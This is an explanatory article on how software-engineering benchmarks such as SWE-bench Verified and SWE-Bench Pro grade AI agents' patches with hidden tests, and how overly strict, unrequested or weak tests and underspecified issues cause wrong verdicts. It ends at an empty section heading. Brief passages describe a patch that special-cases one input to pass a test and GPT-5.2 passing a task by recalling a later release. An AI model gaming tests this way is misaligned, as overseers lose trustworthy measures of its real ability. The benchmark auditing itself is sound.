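# Flawed tests and underspecified issues in software-engineering benchmarks

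## How does a software-engineering benchmark decide that a fix is correct?

A software-engineering benchmark is a set of programming tasks for AI agents, which are language models that can open files, run commands and edit code. Each task gives the agent a real software project and a description of something wrong with it. After the agent changes the code, a program runs a set of tests that the agent has never seen. If they all pass, the task counts as solved. No person reads the agent's code, so the score can't be more accurate than the tests.

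SWE-bench set the pattern for these benchmarks. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, drew 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects, and the best model they tried solved 1.96% of them. Two descendants now matter as much as the original. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI announced in August 2024 in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, has 500 tasks that software developers picked by hand from the original set. SWE-Bench Pro, which Deng and colleagues published in 2025, adds written requirements to the problem descriptions. It has 731 public tasks, which *SWEPatchTest* (2026) takes as its starting point.

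AI companies quote these scores when they release new models. By February 2026 the best score on Verified had reached 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At that level, bad tests could account for a good part of the tasks that remain unsolved, whereas they would hardly matter if the best model solved only 2%.

### From pull request to task

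A software-engineering benchmark is built from records of open-source work on GitHub, a site where projects keep their code. A user who finds a bug or wants a feature files an *issue*, a public ticket describing it. A developer responds with a *pull request* (PR), a proposed code change that often includes tests. Other developers comment, the developer revises the change, and the maintainers merge it into the project if they approve.

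Jimenez and colleagues wrote scripts that turn this record into tasks:

1. Collect the PRs. The 12 projects yielded 93,139.
2. Keep a PR only if the maintainers merged it, if it names an issue it resolves (with a phrase like "fixes #24"), and if it changes a file with "test" somewhere in its path. That left 11,407.
3. Rewind the repository to the commit just before the PR. This is the code the agent will get.
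4. Use the issue's title and body as the prompt. If the PR resolves several issues, join their texts together. Comments from before the PR's first commit go into a separate field, which the paper's experiments left unused.
5. Split the PR in two by file path. Changes to test files become the grading tests. Everything else becomes the *reference fix*, often called the gold patch.
6. Install the old code with the new tests and run them, then apply the reference fix and run them again. Discard the candidate if the installation breaks, or if no test goes from failing to passing.

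This left 2,294 tasks. The median task has 140 words of issue text and a reference fix that changes about 15 lines in a single function, in a codebase of 400,000 lines.

In the last step, the scripts also discarded any task whose first test run produced an ImportError or an AttributeError, since such errors suggest that the tests call a function or class that the reference fix introduced. Developers choose these names more or less arbitrarily, and Jimenez and colleagues wrote that passing such tests "may be an impossible task even for human developers". The builders therefore anticipated one of the main defects in 2023, but their filter did not catch every case. OpenAI later found a task in Verified whose tests import a helper function that the issue never names.

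None of the six steps checks whether the issue text and the tests require the same behavior. That check is hard to automate, and the paper presents the small amount of human work as an advantage because it lets anyone extend the benchmark to new projects easily.

### Grading a patch

The two test runs in the last step sort the tests into groups, and two of the groups do the grading.

*Evaluation tests*, labeled FAIL_TO_PASS in the dataset, fail before the reference fix and pass after it. They are supposed to show whether a patch (the agent's code change) solves the problem. *Regression tests*, labeled PASS_TO_PASS, pass both before and after the fix. They are there to catch a patch that breaks something else. The median task has one evaluation test and 51 regression tests. The benchmark runs only the test files that the PR touched (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified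 evaluate?*), so the regression tests are not the project's whole test suite.

To grade a patch, the marking program restores the old code, adds the PR's tests, applies the patch and runs everything. The task counts as resolved if every evaluation test and every regression test passes. A missing test counts as a failure, and so does a patch that will not apply. The benchmark's headline number is the *resolve rate*, or pass rate:

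resolve rate = tasks on which every grading test passes ÷ all tasks

There is no partial credit. A patch that passes 51 of 52 tests scores the same as an empty file. Jimenez and colleagues define finer labels in an appendix, such as "Partially Resolved" for a patch that breaks nothing but passes only some of the evaluation tests. However, *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) describes how the public leaderboards rank systems by the share of issues fully resolved. A single bad test can therefore cause a correct patch to be marked as a failure, however many good tests it passes.

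Hiding the tests broke with earlier practice. For years before language models got good at automatic program repair, repair tools typically had the failing tests and searched for a change that made them pass, so the tests served as the specification. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) contrasts this with SWE-bench, where a tool works from the issue statement and has no access to the tests. That is closer to what a developer faces when a bug report comes in. It also means that the agent works from the issue statement while the benchmark grades with the tests, and different people may well have written the two at different times.

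### A sound task: the kernS bug

The two documents often agree. SymPy, a Python library for algebra, normally multiplies out the brackets when it turns a string such as `2*(x + y)` into a formula. Its `kernS` function prevents this by putting a dummy symbol in front of the bracket, reading the string as a formula, and then replacing the dummy with 1.

In an older version of SymPy, the variable `kern`, which holds the dummy's name, gets a value only if the string needs a dummy, but the code then reads `kern` whenever the string contains brackets. In `(2*x)/(x-1)`, no bracket comes straight after a multiplication or minus sign, so `kern` is never assigned and the function crashes.

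The issue text is just a few lines: the string, the call to `kernS`, and the error message. The PR's new test is one line:

`assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)`

This is the example from the issue. The reporter never wrote down what `kernS` should return, but the only sensible answer is the same formula. The test doesn't depend on how the developer produces that result. SymPy's current code reads `kern` only in the branch that sets it. A developer could also give `kern` an empty starting value and check for it, or return early when the string needs no dummy. All three fixes pass the test, while the original code fails it.

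OpenAI used this task in 2024 as its example of a good one. An annotator gave the test the best possible grade and commented that it would cover all possible solutions. That seems right for correct solutions, but a patch that recognised this one string and returned the expected formula would also pass, even though the bug would remain for every other string. Annotators graded tests on whether they rejected valid solutions, and could report tests that accepted invalid ones only in a free-text box.

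### What pull-request tests are for

SymPy's developers wrote that line to guard against a known bug, not to grade other people's fixes. *Writing tests*, SymPy's guide for contributors, asks for a new test with every bug fix, one that would have failed before the fix and passes after it, so that the bug cannot come back unnoticed. One line is enough to check for a bug at a known spot.

Whoever writes such a test already knows the fix. Usually the developer who wrote the fix also writes the test, after reading the surrounding code and perhaps after a long discussion about names, edge cases and the wording of messages. OpenAI found that the test in one scikit-learn task requires the exact text of a warning, which the developers had settled on in a PR discussion that the agent cannot see. Such a strict test does no harm inside the project, because only one implementation will ever have to pass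 it. A test that checks too little does little harm there either, because a reviewer reads the code before merging it and can spot what the test would miss.

A benchmark uses tests to judge patches from many sources, without a human reviewer. Ideally, those tests would separate all correct fixes from all wrong ones. The construction pipeline checks only that they distinguish the broken code from the code with the reference fix, so it doesn't establish how they will treat any other version. Every agent submits another version, and Jimenez and colleagues consider it an advantage of the benchmark that models can produce novel solutions that depart from the original PR.

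Benchmark builders generally adopt a project's tests without further review, according to *Probe to Generate* (2026), a paper on strengthening such tests. These are real tests from well-run projects, and Brand and Denain find it reassuring that maintainers vetted and merged every change. That vetting is a good reason to trust the reference fix, but a weaker reason to trust the tests as a check on other fixes, because the maintainers weren't asking whether someone else's fix would pass.

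### Two kinds of wrong verdict

When OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified, it said that if the evaluation tests pass, "this means the edit solves the issue". However, the tests can pass an incorrect fix or fail a correct one.

A *false rejection* is a correct patch that the benchmark grades as a failure. A *false acceptance* is a wrong or incomplete patch that it grades as a success. *AInsteinBench* (2025), a benchmark built from scientific software, calls these false negatives and false positives and attributes them to tests that are too strict or too loose. Experts checked the benchmark for both and rewrote the tests where necessary.

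Program-repair researchers recognized false acceptance early, and they call a patch *plausible* if it passes the tests, whether or not it is correct. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* cites an older study in which researchers examined 84 plausible patches for bugs in Defects4J, a collection of faults in Java programs, and judged only 11 of them correct. The repair tools in that study worked directly from the tests, so the figure does not carry over to SWE-bench, but it shows that passing the tests can be weak evidence that a patch is correct.

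False rejection is easier to overlook. As the scikit-learn warning shows, a patch can fix the reported problem and still fail the developers' tests because it words its message differently. *SWE-ABS* (2026), another paper on strengthening tests, correctly says that passing these tests doesn't prove a patch correct, but it also says that every correct patch must pass them, which the scikit-learn example contradicts.

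Because a patch has to pass every test, adding a test can only turn successes into failures. This improves the benchmark only if the newly rejected patches were wrong, so adding tests, the obvious remedy for false acceptance, is risky. A single task can also produce both false rejections and false acceptances, for example when its test requires an arbitrary function name and omits half of the inputs that used to crash.

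Some correct fixes fail the tests because of the setup the tests run in. If the grading program uses the wrong Python version or operating system, the tests may fail whatever the agent did. In 2024, OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators responded by moving the grading into containers, which are sealed copies of a working software setup.

### What "narrow" means

The vocabulary for these defects is confusing, and "narrow" is the word most likely to mislead. In its February 2026 post, OpenAI called a test narrow if it enforces specific implementation details, and wide if it checks functionality that the problem description never mentions. Both kinds of test reject correct patches. A reader new to the term could easily think a narrow test is one that checks too little, which is nearly the opposite of what OpenAI meant.

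"Wide" can be just as confusing. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, uses "excessively broad" to describe tests that are too weak and let too many patches through, whereas OpenAI's "wide" tests require too much. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (November 2026) still uses "narrow" and "wide" in OpenAI's sense, although OpenAI had already switched to "overly strict" in its July 2026 report on SWE-Bench Pro.

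From here on, "narrow" and "wide" appear only where a source uses them, and the defects go by these names:

| Name | Meaning | Usual result | Names elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overly strict test | Requires one particular implementation where the issue text allows several | False rejection | "Narrow" in OpenAI's February 2026 post; "over-coverage" in *AInsteinBench* |
| Test of unrequested behaviour | Checks functionality the issue text never asks for | False rejection | "Wide" in OpenAI's February 2026 post |
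| Underspecified issue | Omits something the tests require and a competent developer could not infer | False rejection | "Underspecified prompt" in OpenAI's July 2026 post |
| Weak test | Lets a wrong or incomplete fix pass | False acceptance | "Low-coverage" in OpenAI's July 2026 post; "under-coverage" in *AInsteinBench* |

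## How can a test reject a correct fix?

A benchmark can fairly use hidden tests. If an agent's instructions call for a program that reads any valid JSON file, the benchmark may grade the program on a JSON file the agent has never seen. *Relic* (2026), a paper on organizing teams of AI agents, states in an appendix that "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be". A test would break this rule if it also fed the program a YAML file when the instructions mention only JSON and CSV, or if it accepted only one wording of an error log when the instructions merely call for a log.

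Correct patches fail when the tests contain requirements of this kind, or when the tests are simply wrong.

### Tests that require one particular implementation

In the simplest case, a test rejects a correct fix because of a function name. Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, includes pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes. In the issue behind the task pylint-4551, a user pointed out that pyreverse ignores type hints, the annotations that declare what kind of value a variable holds. For a class whose constructor takes `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show something like `a : String`.

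A developer could add this in several places, and could do it in a new function with any name or in no new function at all. Pylint's contributor moved the logic into a shared file, `utils.py`, as reusable functions and wrote unit tests for them, according to the commit message in GitHub's *Use Python type hints for UML generation*. One of the functions is `get_annotation`, and the PR's tests import it by name:

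`from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node`

A patch that draws the right diagram can still fail on this line, because the name `get_annotation` does not appear in the issue text. OpenAI found that many valid solutions to this task fail with import errors.

One missing name can make every test in a file fail. Pytest, the program that runs these tests, has to import a file to find out which tests it contains before it can run them. Python reads the file from the top and stops at the import line with an ImportError because it can't find `get_annotation`. It never reaches the test functions further down, so pytest runs none of them and reports a single error for the file. The grading program finds no results for the individual tests and counts them all as failures, including the tests for `get_visibility`, even though that function may work correctly with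 the agent's patch.

The same error also distorts how the benchmark labels the tests. The old code has no `get_annotation` either, so every test in the file fails before the reference fix, including tests of features that already worked. Those tests pass after the reference fix, so they meet the benchmark's definition of evaluation tests, although they have nothing to do with type hints.

An agent that happened to name its function `get_annotation` might still fail, because the same import line includes `infer_node`, which seems to be another of the PR's new functions. A test in Debian's *test_utils.py*, a later copy of pylint's tests, calls `get_annotation` on parsed code and reads the result's `name` attribute, so a version that returned the type as plain text would also fail.

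Tests that require exact wording can also reject correct fixes. In scikit-learn-14520, the task that requires a particular warning, a user reported that a method of `TfidfVectorizer`, a class that turns documents into tables of word weights, accepts a `copy` argument but ignores it. The user wasn't sure this was a bug and asked whether they had missed something.

The test rejects the obvious fix, which is to make the `copy` argument work by using the caller's value instead of the hard-coded one. The developers had decided to retire the argument, so the test calls the method with `copy=True` and checks for a DeprecationWarning, which Python uses to signal that a feature will be removed. The warning must say that the argument "is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22" and that support for it ends in 0.24. An agent therefore has to guess that the developers wanted the argument gone,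 and then reproduce two sentences of their wording. OpenAI considered this nearly impossible, which seems fair.

In that task, an agent has to guess even the general direction of the fix. In astropy-13033, a task from an astronomy library, the direction is clear and only the wording is open. The issue calls for an exception that lists the required columns missing from a table. The test accepts only one exact message, so an agent could list every missing column clearly and still fail. *PAIChecker* (2026), a study of mismatches between issues and PRs, calls this pattern an "Unspecified Literal".

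The return value a test expects can be just as arbitrary. Django, a Python web framework, has a form element called `SelectDateWidget` with separate menus for day, month and year. Slak reported in *SelectDateWidget can crash with OverflowError* that a visitor could crash a page by sending it an enormous year, such as 1234567821345678. Python can't build a date from a number that large and raises an OverflowError, which the widget did not catch.

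Slak's report traces the crash to a line of code but doesn't specify what the widget should return instead. The evaluation test for the resulting task, django-16667, requires the string `"0-0-0"`.

The widget already handled impossible dates. Its code, excerpted in an earlier Django ticket, *L10N settings conflict with SelectDateWidget* (2019), catches the ValueError that Python raises for a date like February 31 and returns the submitted numbers joined by hyphens, with a zero for any part the user left blank. So the natural fix is to catch OverflowError in the same place and handle it the same way. For Slak's example, this returns `"1234567821345678-1-1"`, so the page no longer crashes and the form can reject the date as invalid. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) uses this fix as an example of a correct patch that the test rejects.

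Slak also took on fixing the bug and attached a patch to the ticket. Someone about to submit the code has little reason to describe in words what it will return. That's fine for Django, but the agent gets the ticket's text without the patch.

### Tests that go beyond the issue

All the tests so far at least concern the feature in the issue, or the argument the user complained about. Other tests check something else altogether. OpenAI's example is sympy-18199, which concerns a function in SymPy for modular arithmetic, where numbers count as equal if they leave the same remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers x that satisfy

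xⁿ ≡ a (mod p)

According to the issue text, `nthroot_mod` misses the solution x = 0 when p divides a. In the example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`, both 17² and 0⁵ leave remainder 0 when divided by 17, so 0 should be among the answers.

For a prime modulus p, a developer can fix this in a line or two by returning 0 whenever `a % p == 0`. Zero is the only root in that case, because a prime that divides xⁿ also divides x.

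However, the PR resolved three issues, and its description says the function "now supports composite moduli", meaning moduli that aren't prime. For example, the solutions of x³ ≡ 0 modulo 8 are 0, 2, 4 and 6. Supporting composite moduli takes much more work, because a general method has to factor the modulus, solve the equation for each prime power and combine the results. The tests cover all three issues, but the prompt includes only the one about the missing zero. OpenAI reports that its models often implemented the described fix correctly and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

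SWE-bench's construction scripts should have prevented this, since they are supposed to join the texts of all the issues that a PR resolves. The PR lists all three issues, each after the word "Fixes", but only the last one appeared in the prompt, and OpenAI doesn't explain why.

Joining the texts would not have helped with django-13794, where the PR resolves a single issue but does more than that issue describes. The issue concerns lazy strings, placeholders that produce their text only when other code needs it. Django uses them to delay translating a phrase until the reader's language is known. In *add filter is unable to concatenate strings with lazy string*, Paroz reported a problem with `add`, a filter for joining two values in page templates. Joining an ordinary string to a lazy one always gave an empty result, because Python could not add the two and the filter hid the error.

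The developers didn't touch the filter. In Django's *Fixed #32208 -- Allowed adding lazy() objects*, the commit that closed the ticket, they taught lazy objects of every type to work with the `+` sign, and they added three tests:

| What the test does | Required result | Does a fix inside the filter pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Joins a string and a lazy string in a template | `stringlazy` | Yes |
| Joins two lazy strings in a template | `stringlazy` | Yes |
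| Adds a lazy 4 and a lazy 5 in Python, with no template | `9` | No |

Suppose an agent changes the filter to convert lazy strings to ordinary ones before joining them. This fixes Paroz's bug, but the patch fails because the lazy integers don't pass through the filter and still can't be added.

A reviewer might well prefer the developers' approach, because the error message in Paroz's report points to the placeholder object, and repairing the object helps any other code that tries to add such an object. But the report's title and description are both about the template filter, and the smaller repair is not incorrect just because a better one exists.

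*PAIChecker* calls this "PR Scope Creep". It's usually harmless, since a developer who already has the file open may as well fix a nearby problem and test it.

Sometimes the extra test covers an input that should never occur. In django-12308, Django's admin pages show stored JSON data in Python's notation instead of as valid JSON, and the reporter proposed fixing this by calling an existing method, `prepare_value`. One test uses a Python dictionary that can't be stored as JSON and requires the page to show it in Python's notation. Aggarwal and Hu found that an agent following the reporter's proposal gets an error on that dictionary and fails.

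Whether to blame the test or the issue text in such cases is partly a matter of taste. OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, uses a footnote to reclassify what the company used to call wide tests as underspecified prompts. A benchmark builder can fix the mismatch by changing either the test or the prompt. For django-13794, the builder could delete the test with the lazy integers or add a sentence about them to the prompt.

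### Tests that are wrong

In the tasks above, the developers' code is correct, but the tests reject other correct code. Occasionally the developers' code has a bug and the test has the same bug.

Flipt is an open-source program for managing feature flags, switches that turn a feature on for some users and off for others. Its release notes for version 1.31.0 announce two new rule operators, "is one of" and "is not one of", which compare a value with a list. The SWE-Bench Pro task flipt-cd2f3b0 is based on their introduction. In the original code, "is not one of" did the same thing as "is one of".

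One test for Flipt applies the operator "is not one of" to the value 3 and the list [5, 3.14159, 4]. Since 3 isn't in the list, the result should be true, but the test requires false. An agent that implements the operator correctly fails the task, because passing requires reproducing a bug in Flipt's code. Flipt's developers later fixed the bug, but the benchmark took its code and tests from the earlier version.

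Benchmark builders run the developers' reference fix against the tests, but this can't expose a mistake that appears in both, because the fix still passes. To find such a mistake, someone has to work out the correct answer independently of the code and the tests.

This is also worse for the agent than an unstated function name. An agent that guesses `get_annotation` can satisfy both the pylint user and the tests, but no version of "is not one of" can both be right and pass. Agents face the same problem when the tests contradict the instructions. OpenAI describes a SWE-Bench Pro task whose prompt specifies, character by character, how to print a table of contents. The prompt's examples have one space before the first vertical bar, but the hidden tests require two, so an agent that follows the prompt exactly fails.

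In pylint-4661, a task in SWE-bench Verified, a user wanted pylint to stop keeping its data in its own folder in the home directory and to follow a common Linux standard, which would put the data in `~/.local/share`. The test requires the cache directory instead. The developers may have had good reasons to treat the data as a cache, and that may even be the better choice for pylint, but a patch that uses the location named in the issue fails. According to Aggarwal and Hu, none of the 30 best public submissions to Verified solves the task.

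### Could a good developer have guessed?

A defender of these tests could argue that bug reports are never complete, and that a software-engineering benchmark should test whether a model can work out the rest from the surrounding code, as developers have to.

It is often right for a test to check behavior that the issue doesn't specify. A bug report about a crash rarely says which exception the code should raise instead. But if the neighboring functions all raise a ValueError for bad input, a developer should do the same, and a test can fairly require it. A developer should also fix closely related inputs, not just the reported one. If benchmarks dropped every test that goes beyond the issue text, agents could pass by patching only the reported example.

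Auditors need a way to tell requirements that a developer could reasonably infer from those a developer could only guess. Aggarwal and Hu base a four-point scale for overly strict tests on a thought experiment. Several competent developers who work in the repository each write a correct fix after reading the issue text, without seeing the tests or the original fix. The auditor considers whether all of these fixes would pass, excluding contrived fixes and those that repair only the literal example. To do this, the auditor lists everything the tests require and marks each item as stated in the issue text, settled by convention or existing code, or open. The test is too strict if a reasonable fix could handle an open item differently from how the test requires.

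OpenAI made a similar distinction in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro. It gave its investigating agents access to each repository so they could separate ambiguity that nearby code resolves from requirements nobody could infer.

An invented name fails this standard. `get_annotation` did not exist in the agent's copy of pylint. The name fits the pattern of an existing function, `get_visibility`, and OpenAI grants that some models might come up with it. But the agent would also have to decide to write a separate function and put it in `utils.py`, and no convention requires either. The scikit-learn warning fails even more clearly, because a developer who knew the project's habits might get the version numbers right but would be unlikely to match the sentences around them.

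A test can also reject a fix for following the codebase's own conventions. In django-16667, a patch fails if it handles bad dates the way the widget already does. In django-11790, the username box on Django's login form had lost its `maxlength` attribute, which limits how much a visitor can type. The test requires the stored value to be the integer 255, but Django's own `CharField` stores such a value as the string `'255'`. A patch that copies `CharField` fails, even though it produces the same web page as the reference fix.

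It isn't always clear whether a test is fair. Aggarwal and Hu give their AI judges an invented example of a fair test, for an issue in which `round_half(2.5)` returns 2.0 instead of 3.0. The test also checks that −2.5 becomes −3.0, which they take to be the only reasonable reading. However, there are two common ways to round a half, away from zero and upwards. Both turn 2.5 into 3.0, but rounding upwards turns −2.5 into −2.0. Unless the existing code or its documentation specifies which to use, the test would reject a correct fix that rounds upwards.

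Agents sometimes pass tests that look unfair. Aggarwal and Hu's judges objected to four of the tasks that the pair had labeled as fine, because the tests require details such as an exact error message or a fixed order for the items in a list. Nearly every top submission passes these tests anyway. Agents can therefore converge on an unstated choice, but we can't infer how often they do from these tasks, because Aggarwal and Hu labeled tasks as fine only if at least 90% of the top submissions solved them.

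An agent can also pass a test by recalling the original fix rather than inferring what the test requires. The tests for django-14725 require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement doesn't explicitly call for. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and OpenAI found in the model's reasoning that it had recalled Django adding the parameter in about version 4.1. The task's code predates that change, so the model was using knowledge of a later release that a developer working at the time could not have had.

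Developers at the time could also get it wrong and try again. A pylint contributor who had picked a different function name would have seen the message "cannot import name 'get_annotation'" and renamed the function within a minute. A scikit-learn contributor could have made the `copy` argument work, then heard from a reviewer that the maintainers preferred to retire it. The agent has to settle both the name and the approach before it submits, without seeing the error or hearing from the reviewer.

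## When does the issue text leave out what the tests require?

In 2024, the developers who screened SWE-bench for OpenAI rated each task's issue text and tests on separate scales from 0 to 3. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* gave them an example for each score. It used scikit-learn-14520, the task with the ignored `copy` argument, as the example both of an issue too vague to show what a successful solution would look like and of tests that check for something different from what the issue is about.

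Both ratings describe the same gap. The tests require a deprecation warning that the issue doesn't mention. An auditor who starts from the issue will call it underspecified, while one who starts from the tests will say they check unrequested behavior. When OpenAI renamed its "wide tests" category "underspecified prompts", it shifted the blame from the tests to the issue text. It also narrowed the category a little, to requirements that a developer could not reasonably infer.

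The two defects can also occur separately. In django-13794, the issue is clear, and only the test with the lazy integers is flawed. A prompt can also omit behavior that no test checks. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, reports many such omissions in DeepSWE, a benchmark whose builders wrote and reviewed their own prompts. The audit generated extra tests that the reference solution passes, then looked for requirements that the prompt doesn't state and that most otherwise successful models skip. By this rule, 29 of the 113 DeepSWE prompts (25.7%) are underspecified. The models had already passed the official tests, so the omissions didn't lower their scores, but they would if the builders added the extra tests to the benchmark.

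### Changing the text or changing the test

In *E2E-SWE*, Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark in which agents write whole programs from a specification. They wrote the tests first, then the specification, and compared the two one check at a time. Whenever a test depended on a choice that the specification left open, they either stated the choice in the specification or relaxed the test to accept any reasonable choice.

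The remedies can produce very different tasks. In sympy-18199, adding the two missing issues to the prompt would require the model to handle composite moduli, while dropping the tests for those issues would leave only the short fix for the missing zero. Both versions would be fair, but a model might well solve only one of them.

Adding text to the prompt works better when the missing requirement is real work of this kind than when it is an arbitrary detail. If the scikit-learn prompt quoted the warning in full, agents could pass, but part of the task would be copying two sentences. If the pylint prompt named `get_annotation` and the file it belongs in, it would give away part of the design. Loosening the test leaves those choices to the agent but may let wrong patches through. For example, a scikit-learn test that accepted any deprecation warning would also accept one that named the wrong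 release.

If the prompt contradicts the tests, the contradictory text needs to be corrected. For the SWE-Bench Pro prompt that shows one space where the tests require two, adding an accurate example without correcting the original would leave the agent with conflicting instructions.

It isn't clear how much better agents would do if the issue text told them what the tests expect. Aggarwal and Hu tried loosening tests, but they left improving the issue text and measuring its effect on agents to future work.

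### Omitted, outdated and misleading text

Sometimes the reporter simply left something out. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, took 112 SWE-bench issues that OpenAI's annotators had rated 2 or 3 for vagueness and sorted the annotators' complaints into six kinds of missing information. An issue could lack several at once:

- guidance on how to implement the change (37% of the issues)
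- outside material, such as documentation behind a link that no longer works (15%)
- steps to reproduce the problem (12%)
- the software version or environment (3%)
- details of the error, and the expected behavior. One of these was missing from 65% of the issues and the other from 33%, but the paper gives the figures one way round in its table and the other way round in its text.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues used GPT-5 to rewrite SWE-bench Verified issues so that each lacked one to three of these kinds of information. They gave 700 of the rewritten issues to an agent running on Seed OSS 36B, an open-weight model. The agent solved 43.8% of the tasks with the full text and 23.7% with the shortened text. Removing the error details seemed to lower the solve rate most, perhaps because an error trace often points to the right file. However, the estimates are too uncertain to firmly rank the kinds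 of information by importance.

The drop is a poor guide to how much natural omissions lower scores today, because GPT-5 removed the information on purpose and the best agents of late 2026 are much stronger than this one. It does show that the agent couldn't recover everything from the code. SWE-bench gives agents nobody to ask about missing details, but in a related experiment, a second model first put questions to GPT-5, which played a user who knew the full issue. With the answers, the agent reached 88% of the success rate it had with the full text.

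Sometimes the missing information is in a discussion that the agent cannot see. Wang, Xu and He describe one such case, sympy-20916, in *PAIChecker*. The original post reports incorrect formatting and gives the expected output, but lacks necessary detail. When a maintainer asked for more, the reporter posted code containing the key information, but the prompt includes only the original post. Jimenez and colleagues named their unused field of early comments "hints" because they expected the comments to suggest how to solve the problem, but in sympy-20916 a developer needs the reporter's comment to understand what the problem is.

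An issue can also be complete when the reporter writes it but out of date by the time someone fixes it. If the maintainers discuss the request and agree on different behavior, an agent that follows the original text will build something they have decided against. OpenAI told its annotators not to read the discussion below the issue, since the agent wouldn't see it either. That was the right instruction for judging whether the text is clear, but it meant that a clearly written but outdated request could get the best possible score for clarity. An annotator could notice the change only later, when comparing the issue with the tests and the reference fix.

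Other issues steer a model toward the wrong behavior or contradict the tests. OpenAI's July 2026 audit put these in a separate category, misleading prompts. Bug reporters often suggest a fix, and that fix may fail the tests, as with `prepare_value` in django-12308.

The issue text can even describe a different problem from the one the tests check. In DVC, a tool for managing data files, a developer's pull request fixed issue 4504 but was accidentally linked to issue 4796. A script that relies on this link would pair the tests for issue 4504 with the description of issue 4796, so an agent could fix the described problem correctly and still fail.

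### What the code can settle

Most bug reports leave some details unspecified, usually without causing problems. On OpenAI's scale for issue text, a score of 1 means there are "some blanks to fill in" but a sensible interpretation exists. SWE-bench Verified kept tasks with scores of 0 or 1 and excluded any task that at least one annotator scored 2 or 3.

Annotators were instructed to imagine an experienced engineer who has the whole codebase but can't ask for clarification, so the issue doesn't have to state what the engineer can work out from the code. The agents in *E2E-SWE* start from an empty folder, so Ding and colleagues required the specification to state every tested behavior unless a standard convention in the field determines it.

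An auditor who reads only the issue and the tests can mistake ordinary ambiguity for a missing requirement, because an existing convention in the repository may settle the detail. Aggarwal and Hu acknowledge this weakness in their AI judges, which don't see the repository.

Whether a task is fair can also depend on the agent's tools. An issue that relies on a link to outside documentation may be adequate only for an agent that can browse the web. Wang and colleagues count such an issue as valid if no developer asked for clarification, but they concede that it is invalid for an agent without web access.

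### A manual check of all 500 Verified tasks

In *PAIChecker*, Wang, Xu and He examined all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified by hand to see how often a pull request (PR) and its issue fail to match, even in a benchmark that people had already screened. For each task, they collected the issue and its discussion, along with the PR's description, review comments, commits and changed files. They then grouped the mismatches into patterns. A second author reviewed the draft categories, and a third helped resolve disagreements.

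They found mismatches in 68 tasks, or 13.6%, and sorted them into five patterns:

| Pattern | What went wrong | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective PR | The PR introduces a bug or fixes the problem only partly, so the developers have to follow up | 30 | sympy-13852: the PR fixes the reported bug but makes tests fail at random |
| PR scope creep | The PR does more than the issue asks | 22 | sphinx-10614: the PR closes three issues, but the prompt contains only one |
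| Incomplete specification | Later discussion supplies or changes part of the request | 18 | sympy-20916: the reporter posts essential code only after a maintainer asks |
| Follow-up PR | The PR completes or corrects an earlier one | 3 | django-12125: an earlier PR fixed part of the problem, and this one fixes what remained |
| Unspecified literal | A test demands an exact text or value that the issue doesn't give | 1 | astropy-13033: the test accepts only one wording of an error message |

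The counts add up to 74 because some tasks fit more than one pattern.

In 12 of the 22 tasks with scope creep, the PR resolves several issues but the prompt contains only one, as in sympy-18199. In the other ten, the developers also added features or fixed other bugs. A PR that lists several issues isn't necessarily a problem, though. The PR behind mypy-11632, a task from another dataset, lists four issues as fixed, but they are duplicate reports of a single bug.

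Incomplete specifications include the first two kinds of hidden discussion. In 12 of the 18 tasks, the reporter added details later. In the other six, the PR addresses a new problem raised in the discussion.

Only scope creep, incomplete specifications and unspecified literals directly involve a gap between the issue text and the tests. Allowing for overlaps, they affect between 35 and 41 tasks, or 7% to 8% of the benchmark. The 13.6% figure is higher because it also includes defective and follow-up PRs, which make up 33 of the 74 labels and concern the quality or history of the developers' work. A PR can introduce a bug elsewhere even though its issue is clear and its tests are fair. If a PR fixes only part of the problem, its tests may well be too lenient. A follow-up PR may make the task easier, because the agent starts from code that already contains part of the solution.

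### Mismatches and agents' results

Mismatches are much more common among tasks that few or no agents solve. Wang and colleagues checked how 131 agents on the public leaderboard had done on each task. Of the 34 tasks that no agent had solved, 14 (41.2%) had a mismatch. The share fell steadily with the number of agents that had solved a task, to 5.7% among tasks that more than 100 had solved.

The paper cautions that the correlation between mismatches and failures is not evidence that the mismatches caused the failures. A hard problem often needs a large change, and a large change is more likely to contain a bug, need a follow-up or include other fixes. Difficulty could therefore produce both the failures and some of the mismatches. The other 20 unsolved tasks fit none of the five patterns. Some may be hard, and others may have defects that the study didn't count.

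Agents can also solve many of the mismatched tasks. When Wang and colleagues removed all 68 and recalculated the scores on the remaining 432, the average pass rate rose by 2.77 percentage points, with individual agents ranging from a loss of 0.24 points to a gain of 4.49. The average increase implies that the agents had solved mismatched tasks about 20 points less often than the others. That gap is large, but it would be much larger if every mismatch made a task impossible.

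The removal changed the rank of 84 of the 131 agents and nine of the top ten positions. Most agents moved only one or two places. The largest rise was five places and the largest fall was four.

These ranking changes are hard to interpret because agents' scores are close together. In Aggarwal and Hu's list of the top 30 submissions to Verified, adjacent submissions rarely differ by more than three solved tasks out of 500. Removing 68 tasks at random would also reorder some submissions, and *PAIChecker* doesn't report how many would move. The study therefore shows that the rankings depend on which tasks the benchmark includes, but not how much of the reordering comes from the mismatches.

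### Checking other datasets automatically

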